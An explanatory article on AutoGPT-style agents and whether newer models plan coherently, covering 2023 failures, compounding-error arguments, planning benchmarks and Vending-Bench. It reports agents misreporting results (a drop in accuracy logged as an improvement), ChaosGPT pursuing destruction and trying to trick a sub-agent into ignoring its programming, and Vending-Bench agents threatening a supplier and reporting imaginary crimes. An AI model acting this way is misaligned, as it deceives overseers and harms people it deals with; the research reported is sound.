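# Have stronger models turned incoherent AI agents into coherent strategists?

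## What were AutoGPT-style agents, and how did they fail?

A language model is a program that responds to text by writing text. On its own, it replies to a person's instruction and then does nothing until the person writes again. In an AI agent, a second program prompts the model in the person's place. It carries out each action the model proposes, such as a web search, then sends back the result and prompts the model for the next action.

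AutoGPT and BabyAGI made such agents widely known in the spring of 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to *What is AutoGPT?* (Belcic). Two weeks later, *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reported that the project had collected 44,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, in seven days on the code-sharing site GitHub. BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, was a far smaller program, with 140 lines of code. Users gave these programs broad goals and let them run. In many runs, the agents ended up repeating themselves or drifting from their goals. Some observers attributed this to an inherent limit of language models, and others to weak models, short context and poor memory.

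An agent stack is a language model and its scaffold, which is the program around the model: the loop, the tools, the memory and any other agents it directs. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one step.

Goals differ too. An open-ended goal, such as "increase net worth", names an outcome to pursue, with no fixed steps and no natural point of completion. A set task has a defined end state that somebody can check, such as buying a faux leather storage box of a given size for less than 160 dollars.

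### How the loop worked

Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, read through the code of AutoGPT and similar programs for an article on the site of the investment firm Sequoia. A run of AutoGPT went through these steps:

1. The user enters a role and one or more goals.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt. It contains the goals, a list of permitted commands and as much of the earlier reasoning and actions as fits.
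3. The model replies in a fixed format, with some reasoning, a short plan and one command. A further call to the model can ask whether the proposed action is good or bad, and why.
4. The scaffold pauses for the user's approval or comments. In "continuous mode" it skips this pause.
5. The scaffold carries out the command, which may be to search Google, open a web page, read or write a file, run code or start another agent.
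6. The scaffold adds the result to the history, and can also save it in a store outside the model.
7. The scaffold builds the next prompt, and the run continues from step 2.

AutoGPT had no real task list separate from its plan, which was a few lines that the model wrote anew in each reply. BabyAGI did keep a list. Its script took the top task, asked the model to complete it, and stored the answer. A second call gave the model the objective, the latest result and the current list, and asked for new tasks. A third call put the list in order. The loop had no exit, so the script kept repeating these steps with each new top task.

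The basic version of BabyAGI also had no tools, so it "executed" a task by writing text about it. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a library of components for building applications on language models, describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

The model kept nothing between calls, so each prompt had to contain everything it needed about the run. In LangChain's version of AutoGPT, the scaffold built each prompt from the goals, recent messages, the user's input and passages retrieved from an external memory. Every prompt therefore included the goals, but it left out early search results that no longer fit, unless the memory returned them, and the contents of any file the model had not just opened. The model could observe the outside world only through the text that commands returned.

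*AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) records that the standard instructions told the model its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and that it should immediately save important information to files. They also said that thinking about similar events would help it remember past ones. This advice suits a memory that retrieves stored passages by their similarity to the current text, but a badly worded thought could then retrieve the wrong passage or nothing useful.

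### A run with the goal of making money

*AutoGPT's Prompt* contains the instructions for an agent named Entrepreneur-GPT, whose role was to develop and run businesses. Its three goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses on its own. It was supposed to make decisions without the user's help and prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications".

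A run with goals of this kind, pieced together from several recorded cases, might start with the model writing that it needs information on the current state of the market and calling for a Google search. Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, logged this kind of opening after entering an investment goal. The search returns some general articles. The model then drafts a plan to research trends, identify opportunities and select the best one, and the scaffold saves the plan to a file.

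The agent turns next to the Twitter account. It tries to open a tweet and gets error 403, which means the site has refused access. Chen describes agents that got stuck at this point because they did not connect the error with not being logged in. The agent then asks for a file of customer notes that nobody has written. Some steps later, its first search is no longer in the prompt, so it researches the market again. By this point it has sold nothing, and the user has paid for every call to the model.

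Most of these steps were sensible on their own. A person starting a business might well begin by looking at the market. But the agent didn't use the results of one step in the next. The loop also had no measure of net worth, so the only ongoing assessment of progress was what the model wrote about it.

### The recurrent failures

The most visible fault of these agents was repetition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* observed in 2023 that AutoGPT and similar agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. They could also repeat work that had gone well. According to a May 2023 version of Wikipedia's article *Auto GPT*, the program usually did not retain how it had completed a task, and when it had written a program to do the task, it often failed to use it.

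The same article reports that AutoGPT had trouble breaking tasks down and recognizing how goals overlap. In a bad case, the subtasks would only restate the goal. "Increase net worth" might become "find ways to earn money", "choose the most profitable way" and "carry it out", none of which is a concrete action the agent can take right away. BabyAGI produced new tasks after every result, so it could lengthen such a list for as long as the script ran.

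In other runs, the agent followed each result to a new topic without returning to the purpose of the search. Every prompt included the goals, but the latest result had more influence on the next command.

The most damaging fault was acting on things that did not exist. When Chen ran a birthday-planning agent, the model asked to read a nonexistent file called "daughter_preferences.txt". Agents could also invent their own successes. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, built an agent that tried to improve machine-learning programs. In one run, the original program classified 51.80% of test images correctly and the agent's altered version 26.35%, but the model recorded this as a 10% improvement. It also confirmed the claim in the "Fact Check" entry of its reply, which was meant to catch such errors.

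That agent ran on Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, and was not AutoGPT. But AutoGPT also relied on a model reviewing its own output, and this case shows how little protection that could give. On the image task, Huang and colleagues found that the agent invented knowledge or results in 20% of the Claude-1 runs and got stuck correcting its own code in 40%. With GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, the agent avoided both problems but failed more often because of bad plans, mostly ones it made in the opening steps and could not recover from.

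### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave a modified AutoGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and posted a video of the run. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the program ran in continuous mode and used GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes the run. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract like-minded followers. It started a second agent to do more research on weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching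 Google. At the time of the article, the run's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* later reported that the account had more than 7,000 followers, but ChaosGPT still showed few destructive capabilities.

Parts of this resemble strategy. According to The Decoder, the model reasoned that it needed power before it could have such a weapon, and that influence over people would bring power. Yet the user had described the character as "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative" and had listed manipulating humanity among its goals, so the model hardly came up with these moves on its own. The moves also fitted together badly, since the model planned to end humanity while staying within the law. The Center for AI Safety judged that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to do serious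 harm, but warned that a single person could give a more capable system the same instruction.

### What researchers measured in 2023

*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, June 2023) reports tests of several models in an AutoGPT-style loop in two simulated environments. Such tests can measure a failure rate, which demonstrations and anecdotes cannot. WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. The agent receives a shopping request and succeeds only if the product, attributes, options and price all match. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The researchers compared the agents with smaller models trained by imitation learning, which means they had learned from examples of how to do these particular tasks.

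| Model | Success on WebShop (50 requests) | Success on ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation learning | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Vicuna, an openly available model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not produce replies in the required format. GPT-4 beat imitation learning on WebShop by less than one purchase in 50 in a single run, which is too small a lead to mean much. Its lead on ALFWorld is solid, especially since GPT-4 had 35 steps for each game and the imitation learner had 50. Claude scored low on ALFWorld even though it completed 79.1% of the games. Only about a tenth of those completions were correct, which suggests that it often treated a chore as done when it was not.

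Large language models were not the only agents in the study that looped. The worst loops that Yang and colleagues printed came from the imitation learner, which in one game went to the same cabinet dozens of times in a row. When the researchers passed the imitation learner's suggestions to the language models, GPT-3.5 got caught up in the repetitive advice, and its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. GPT-4 ignored most of the advice, and its success rate rose slightly, to 51.5%.

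In October 2023 Huang and colleagues published MLAgentBench, a collection of 15 machine-learning tasks. On most of them, an agent succeeded if it improved on a simple starting program by more than 10%. They gave AutoGPT, running on Claude-1, 25 attempts at each task, with at most 50 actions per attempt. Their own agent, using the same model, did much better on five tasks. On most of the others, every agent using Claude-1 scored close to zero, so those results can't be used to compare the agents.

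A later version of the paper gives exact figures for newer models. Over 13 tasks, AutoGPT succeeded in 2.9% of runs with GPT-4-turbo and 13.5% with Claude 3 Opus. The researchers' own scaffold succeeded in 26.0% and 37.5% of runs with the same models, so AutoGPT's poor record was partly due to its scaffold.

The tasks used by Huang and colleagues are set tasks as defined above, like those in WebShop and ALFWorld, because a program can check each result. Huang and colleagues call theirs open-ended because the agent may choose its own method. The runs were also short, with action limits for the language models ranging from 20 to 50. These benchmarks measure how often the agents of 2023 could finish a small job, not what an agent does over a month when given the goal "increase net worth".

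### Persistence, coherence and consequentialist behaviour

Judging such a month requires separating three properties. Persistence means continuing to act over a long run, whether or not the actions help. BabyAGI was persistent by design because its script kept prompting the model. Coherence is the degree to which a run's actions serve one goal and do not undo each other. Consequentialist behaviour means choosing actions for their expected effect on a later outcome, including useful steps that nobody asked for.

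An agent can be persistent without being coherent. Suppose an agent runs a small shop and is trying to increase its profit. It reorders forty crates of lemonade every morning but never checks the order against what is on the shelves. By the second week, the storeroom is full and there is no money left for milk.

Another agent in the same shop checks the past week's sales, reorders what is running low and keeps prices above cost. Its orders and prices support each other, and the shop makes a steady profit. The agent acts coherently and with a little foresight, as any stock plan requires. But it could do all this by applying an ordinary rule of shopkeeping to the day's figures, without working out the later effects of its choices.

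Suppose a rival then opens across the street, and the agent sells lemonade at a loss for two months, expecting the rival to close and prices to go up again. This is consequentialist behaviour, whether or not the plan works, because the agent's only reason for losing money on each sale is the later outcome. Nobody asked the agent to do this, and it could break competition law in many countries.

The low price alone would not prove it, because an agent might sell below cost after misreading an invoice, or because price wars are common in the model's training text. It would be better evidence if the agent calculated the rival's likely losses before cutting the price, and changed course on learning that the rival had enough money to hold out for years.

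## Did the failures show that language models cannot hold a long plan?

Some observers took the failures of 2023 as evidence that a program that writes its output one piece at a time cannot hold a long plan, however large it gets. Researchers have since tested some of the predictions that this view implies about later models.

### The case for a deep limit

The best-known argument comes from Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023. Language models are called autoregressive because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites LeCun's slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, which included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

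*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets out LeCun's argument in order to attack it. If every token has the same small chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, then all n tokens of an answer are right with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1%, it falls to about 37% after 100 tokens. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still uses the argument, describing it as a structural weakness that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. Larger models write text in the same way, so if LeCun's argument is right, they will also go wrong on long outputs.

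Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that models do "approximate retrieval", rebuilding a plausible answer from patterns in their training text, and never search for a plan. His group tested this on Blocks World, an exercise in restacking blocks into a given arrangement, and GPT-4 found a correct plan in 30% of cases. The group then renamed the actions and objects. This left the logic unchanged, so it would not affect a system that worked from the rules. Ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the new names, but GPT-4's success rate collapsed.

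Kambhampati also explains why models can appear to plan. A model can easily list what a wedding involves, but nobody will carry out the list exactly as written. In an executable plan, the conditions for every step must be met, and no step may interfere with another. People who already know the answer can also steer a model towards it with their follow-up questions. In his group's tests, letting the model check its own plans made the results worse, because it approved bad plans and rejected good ones. AutoGPT relied on this kind of self-review.

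On this view, larger models will do better on familiar problems but fail again when those problems are disguised. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model suggest plans and a separate, reliable program verify them.

Another argument came from a 2023 debate on an online AI safety forum over whether a loop like AutoGPT's could turn GPT-4 into a real agent. One participant argued that a minimal loop would be enough if the model were capable of this, and that no improvement to the loop would help if it were not. The participant thought that any real thinking happens in the calculations behind each token, and that the written monologue is a much weaker substitute. If ever larger models kept failing in the same way inside such a loop, the participant reasoned, the architecture was probably at fault. The participant believed that GPT-4 was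 failing just as GPT-3 or GPT-2 would have, but admitted that some trivial change to the loop might prove this wrong.

### What the compounding formula implies

For an agent, a step, such as a search or a file edit, is a more useful unit than a token. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins the run, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The agent succeeds half the time when p^n = 0.5, which gives a run length of n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

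| Success rate per step (p) | Success over 100 steps | Length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

LeCun is right that the feasible task length is finite at any fixed p below 1, but it grows without limit as p approaches 1. When p is close to 1, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task ten times as long. The length would have a permanent limit only if the error rate could not fall below some minimum above zero, and the formula sets no such minimum.

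Sinha and colleagues therefore use the same formula to argue for building better models. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain in a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. They point out that the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, can keep doubling steadily even as the gains per step shrink.

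The formula implies that an agent can handle far fewer steps when it must be reliable. With 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, but it can take on only about 10 if it must succeed 99% of the time.

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct in 0.004% of cases. Models routinely write longer answers that are coherent, so either their error rate is far lower or most tokens matter little. Arbuzov and colleagues favour the second explanation. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If 90 of the 1,000 tokens are critical, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are safe, the answer is right 40% of the time.

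They also suggest that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text, which would make the decline gentler than exponential and might stop it. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on the same benchmark. If the critical share stayed at 9%, the decline would still be exponential, but slower.

### Errors that agents repair, and errors that cause more

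The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but agents can recover from many of them. When a program crashes, for example, the scaffold returns the error message and the model can correct the code. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and notices and fully repairs nine out of ten. Lasting errors then occur in only 0.1% of steps, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes mistakes just as often. The agent has to notice the mistake, though, which the Claude-1 agent failed to do when it recorded a large loss of accuracy as an improvement. And some actions, such as sending money to the wrong supplier, may be impossible to undo.

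The formula also assumes that a mistake leaves the chance of later mistakes unchanged. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) drops this assumption in a simple model, where the chance of error at each step is a base rate q plus a constant c times the sum of the chances at all earlier steps. The chance at step t is then q(1 + c)^(t − 1). If q is 1% and c is 0.02, the chance reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are illustrative, and the paper does not fit its model to data.

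A language model might well behave like this, because its basic training teaches it to continue the text in front of it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) raises the possibility that a model can recognize its earlier output as wrong and still produce more like it, as if that were the task. AutoGPT's prompts included a record of earlier steps, which could contain many mistakes.

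### Execution without planning

A long task can fail because the plan is bad or because the agent carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues built a test of the second problem alone. They give the model a dictionary in which each of 100 common five-letter words stands for a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they give it a word, and it has to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the total after these two words is 57. Because the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge and the sequence of words is the plan, a wrong total is a failure of execution.

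The researchers first tested two families of openly available models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce that fall. First-turn accuracy was higher, so using it in the formula gives a far too optimistic forecast. The models made almost no errors when tested separately on looking up numbers and on adding pairs of numbers, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

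Larger models lasted many more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step.

Within a run, accuracy fell from turn to turn. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers contained no errors, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm, though this loss almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred even in Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

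This result supports the deep-limit view, because larger models share the flaw in step-by-step generation. But models that reason before answering did not have this flaw. Qwen3's developers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to rewarded outcomes, to train its "thinking" versions to write out their reasoning first. The accuracy of these versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

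Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training may have taught the models to aim for getting the task right instead of continuing the text. The test also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling them to recheck the total did not solve the problem either, and the extra text filled the context window sooner.

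The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four words, while its thinking version, R1, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. The compounding formula gives GPT-5 an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, but this may differ from its accuracy on individual operations because it could recheck its work before answering. In theory, a model could add many numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do that way. Reasoning before answering again made a large difference.

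Adding numbers is far simpler than running an agent with many possible actions and several good ways to proceed. Sinha and colleagues therefore searched annotated records of failed agent runs for cases where earlier mistakes led to more mistakes of the same kind. They found this pattern in roughly 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. These figures are rough because the researchers classified the failures by hand, but they suggest that much of the repetition in AutoGPT-style runs could have come from earlier mistakes in the agent's own record.

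Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models fail at planning or at execution. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that these models' accuracy collapsed on long versions of simple puzzles, and took this as a limit of their reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed the right plan for many steps before making a mistake. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) likewise argues that models fail on long tasks because attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, is imprecise when many tokens are similar. Its formula matched the observed error rates in several tasks, including some in which the researchers had given the model the algorithm.

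### Planning tests on newer models

None of this addresses Kambhampati's complaint that models cannot make the plan in the first place. His group had turned its experiments into PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that includes a disguised version of Blocks World called Mystery Blocksworld. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did well on it, but *LLMs Still Can't Plan* reports that the model's performance tended to fall as the plans got longer, while an ordinary planning program solved every case. The study concluded that the gains were neither general nor robust.

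Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported much stronger results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps, compared with at most 5 blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench's Blocks World tasks. Each model received the formal rules, the starting position and the goal, and had to write out the whole plan without tools. A separate program then checked the plan, so a plausible outline got no credit. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, as in Kambhampati's disguise test.

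| System | Tasks solved, normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won a track at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and one processor core for each task, while the language models used far more computing power. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of its 245 solved tasks when the names were changed, which contradicts the prediction that language models' performance would collapse.

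The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure alone. But this can't explain the result, because in the four domains it did not recognise, it solved 134 tasks with random names, against 141 with normal ones. In the recognised domains it also solved seven fewer tasks with random names, from a smaller total.

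Other details fit Kambhampati's account better. The models did particularly well in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a well-known method that needs little search. In Sokoban, where one careless push can trap a box permanently, Gemini solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Any valid plan counted as a success, and Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest one.

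Results on PlanBench still vary between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of tasks on average without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between types of task, and GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a planning system. So language models can now produce long, executable plans unaided, but not every recent model does so reliably.

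These tasks are also defined in advance and set in a static world, where the rules are complete, every action has its stated effect and nobody acts against the plan. An agent with the goal "increase net worth" has to discover most of the rules itself and revise its plan when a customer or supplier does something unexpected.

### Did larger models keep failing in the same way?

The forum argument depends on larger models repeating the failures of smaller ones, and results from 2023 were already evidence against this. GPT-4 failed for different reasons than Claude-1 in the machine-learning tests, and it did far better than GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld. Planning results since then show a much larger improvement, from no solved tasks with GPT-3.5 to 205 with GPT-5.

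The participant was also too pessimistic about scaffolds. With the same model, the scaffold that Huang and colleagues built succeeded far more often than AutoGPT, though it didn't turn the model into a general strategist.

The emphasis on the model has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues used no agent scaffold, so the improvement in their tests came from the models. Yet part of it came through the written monologue that the forum participant had dismissed. Reasoning in text before answering let DeepSeek-R1 complete more than 100 additions, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without it, failed at four. If the same kind of language model can gain this much from further training, its earlier failures are weak evidence that the architecture cannot hold a long plan.

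### What Kambhampati and LeCun say now

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models often work, but in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he disputes the usual explanation of why. He regards them as ordinary language models with more specific training, and still considers their method closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. He compares the text they write before an answer to mumbling to jog one's memory. In his view, it makes a good answer easier to retrieve but may not describe how the model found it.

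His lab has some evidence for this. When it replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating such text as a record of thought. This weakens one kind of evidence for consequentialist behaviour. If a shop-running agent writes down a rival's likely losses before cutting its prices, the calculation may not have led to the cut.

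Kambhampati's present view supports fewer predictions than his earlier one, since a model that retrieves well enough can pass any given test. He still predicts that a model can follow a procedure only about as far as its training has prepared it to, a limit he calls the inference horizon. He told Quanta Magazine that newer models seem to have extended this limit, though unevenly. He also credits some of the success of agents to the conventional software that guides and checks their output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which sells such models, replied that they reason as a human would. He attributed the Apple results to a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have, but the article cites no new test to confirm this.

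LeCun has conceded less. In a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026, he called language models very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He too has a commercial interest in the answer, because he now heads AMI Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars to develop an alternative to language models.

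LeCun's main argument in these later statements concerns prediction, not compounding errors. He holds that an agent needs a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. The agent can then compare actions by their predicted results before choosing one. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his claim, in an April 2026 lecture, that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions. If this is true, they are hardly capable of consequentialist behaviour.

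LeCun qualifies the claim in two ways that make it hard to test. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he accepts that systems search when they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he no longer counts them as pure language models. He also makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. Planning from formal rules arguably falls under the same exception, so he could accept every result in the planning table without changing his position.

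Research into whether language models form world models has produced mixed results. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, but it developed an internal representation of the board and used this to play. In a later study, models learned to give almost flawless driving directions for New York City, yet their internal map contained impossible streets. A model with such a map could do well on familiar routes but fail when a road is closed. An agent running a business could fail in a similar way when a supplier goes bankrupt or a rival changes its prices.

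## Were weak models, short context and poor memory to blame?

In the spring of 2023, other observers blamed the same failures on AutoGPT being unfinished. It was a few weeks old, and they expected ordinary engineering to remove most of its faults. They thought a scaffold could detect and break loops, and better memory would stop the agent from repeating its research. Some supporters thought GPT-4's main bottlenecks were access to information and long-term memory, and that an agent that overcame them might come close to general intelligence. One observer guessed in April 2023 that economically important uses would begin with something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year.

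Adjusting the scaffold did not quickly make agents coherent. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) that most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023. In the second half of 2024, however, developers began to release agents that could consistently complete multi-step tasks. These agents still ran on language models, so something had improved. There are several possible explanations under the repair view, and each needs its own test.

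### Five explanations in one

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, complain that researchers often confuse context length with memory. Context length is a property of the model, while memory is a property of the whole agent stack and depends on whether information from one step is still available many steps later. A scaffold can keep an agent with a short context window working on a long task by summarising as it goes. Even a model with an enormous window has no lasting memory if nothing carries over between sessions.

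Context length, memory, scaffold design, the model's general ability and its training on multi-step tasks can all vary separately. A clean experiment would change one of them and hold the others constant.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | The number of tokens the model receives at each step | Model, notes, tools and task |
| Poor memory | Whether the agent can save and retrieve notes | Model, context length, other tools and task |
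| Bad scaffold | The loop, tools and instructions | Model and task |
| Weak model | The model | Scaffold and task |
| Too little multi-step training | Whether the training includes long runs of actions | Original model, scaffold and task |

Few real comparisons change only one factor. A new model usually comes with different training and often with a longer context window, so the improvement in agents between 2023 and 2025 fits all five explanations.

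### A vending machine run by a simple loop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with 500 dollars and pays a fee of 2 dollars a day. It has to find suppliers, order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. These jobs are easy individually but hard to keep doing for months. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale price. Entrepreneur-GPT's first goal in 2023 was also to increase its net worth.

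The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and writes to them. If the address is real, GPT-4o writes a reply based on real information about that supplier, and the goods arrive a few days after an order. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving products from the storeroom into the machine. Each product has a reference price, a usual number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales react to price changes. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference would reduce sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

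The scaffold resembles AutoGPT's. At each step it passes the model only the last 30,000 tokens of the run. To make up for this, the agent can write to a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that retrieves passages by similarity. If the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold prompts it to continue its mission. Backlund and Petersson kept the loop simple because a more elaborate one might have favoured particular models. They ran each model five times, and most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens.

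| Player | Average final net worth (dollars) | Worst run (dollars) | Average day when sales stopped | Average day when memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | 844 | 844 | still selling at the end (day 67) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594 | 439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 582 | 421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 572 | 476 | 15 | 9 |
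| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 373 | 264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 338 | 157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 274 | 274 | 25 | 111 |

The best model ended with about eight times the net worth of the worst. Because every model used the same scaffold, these results support the "weak model" explanation.

Results varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average depends on a single good run, since the other four failed within days without a sale.

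In its best run, Sonnet kept track of the remaining stock and average daily sales of each product, and it noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the human player did not notice. It followed the same routine for the entire run. But it kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage, so even this run was only partly coherent. It also wrote long summaries of the day to its scratchpad every evening and never reread them.

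### The run that wrote to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent thought its first orders had arrived when they were still on the way, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It misremembered the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team and finally announced the business had closed.

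The simulation kept charging the daily fee. The agent took this for theft and sent a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. Later it declared that, under the laws of the universe, the business did not physically exist. The scaffold continued to prompt it until message 1,076, long after the agent had stopped doing anything useful.

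Most of the breakdowns started with the same small mistake. A confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods were there, although they could arrive later in the day. A person would have waited or checked again in the afternoon. The agents instead set off to solve a problem that did not exist:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily threats, which culminated in a "1-second notice" and a demand for 30,926.50 dollars.
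- o3-mini began to write out its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect, and did so for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.
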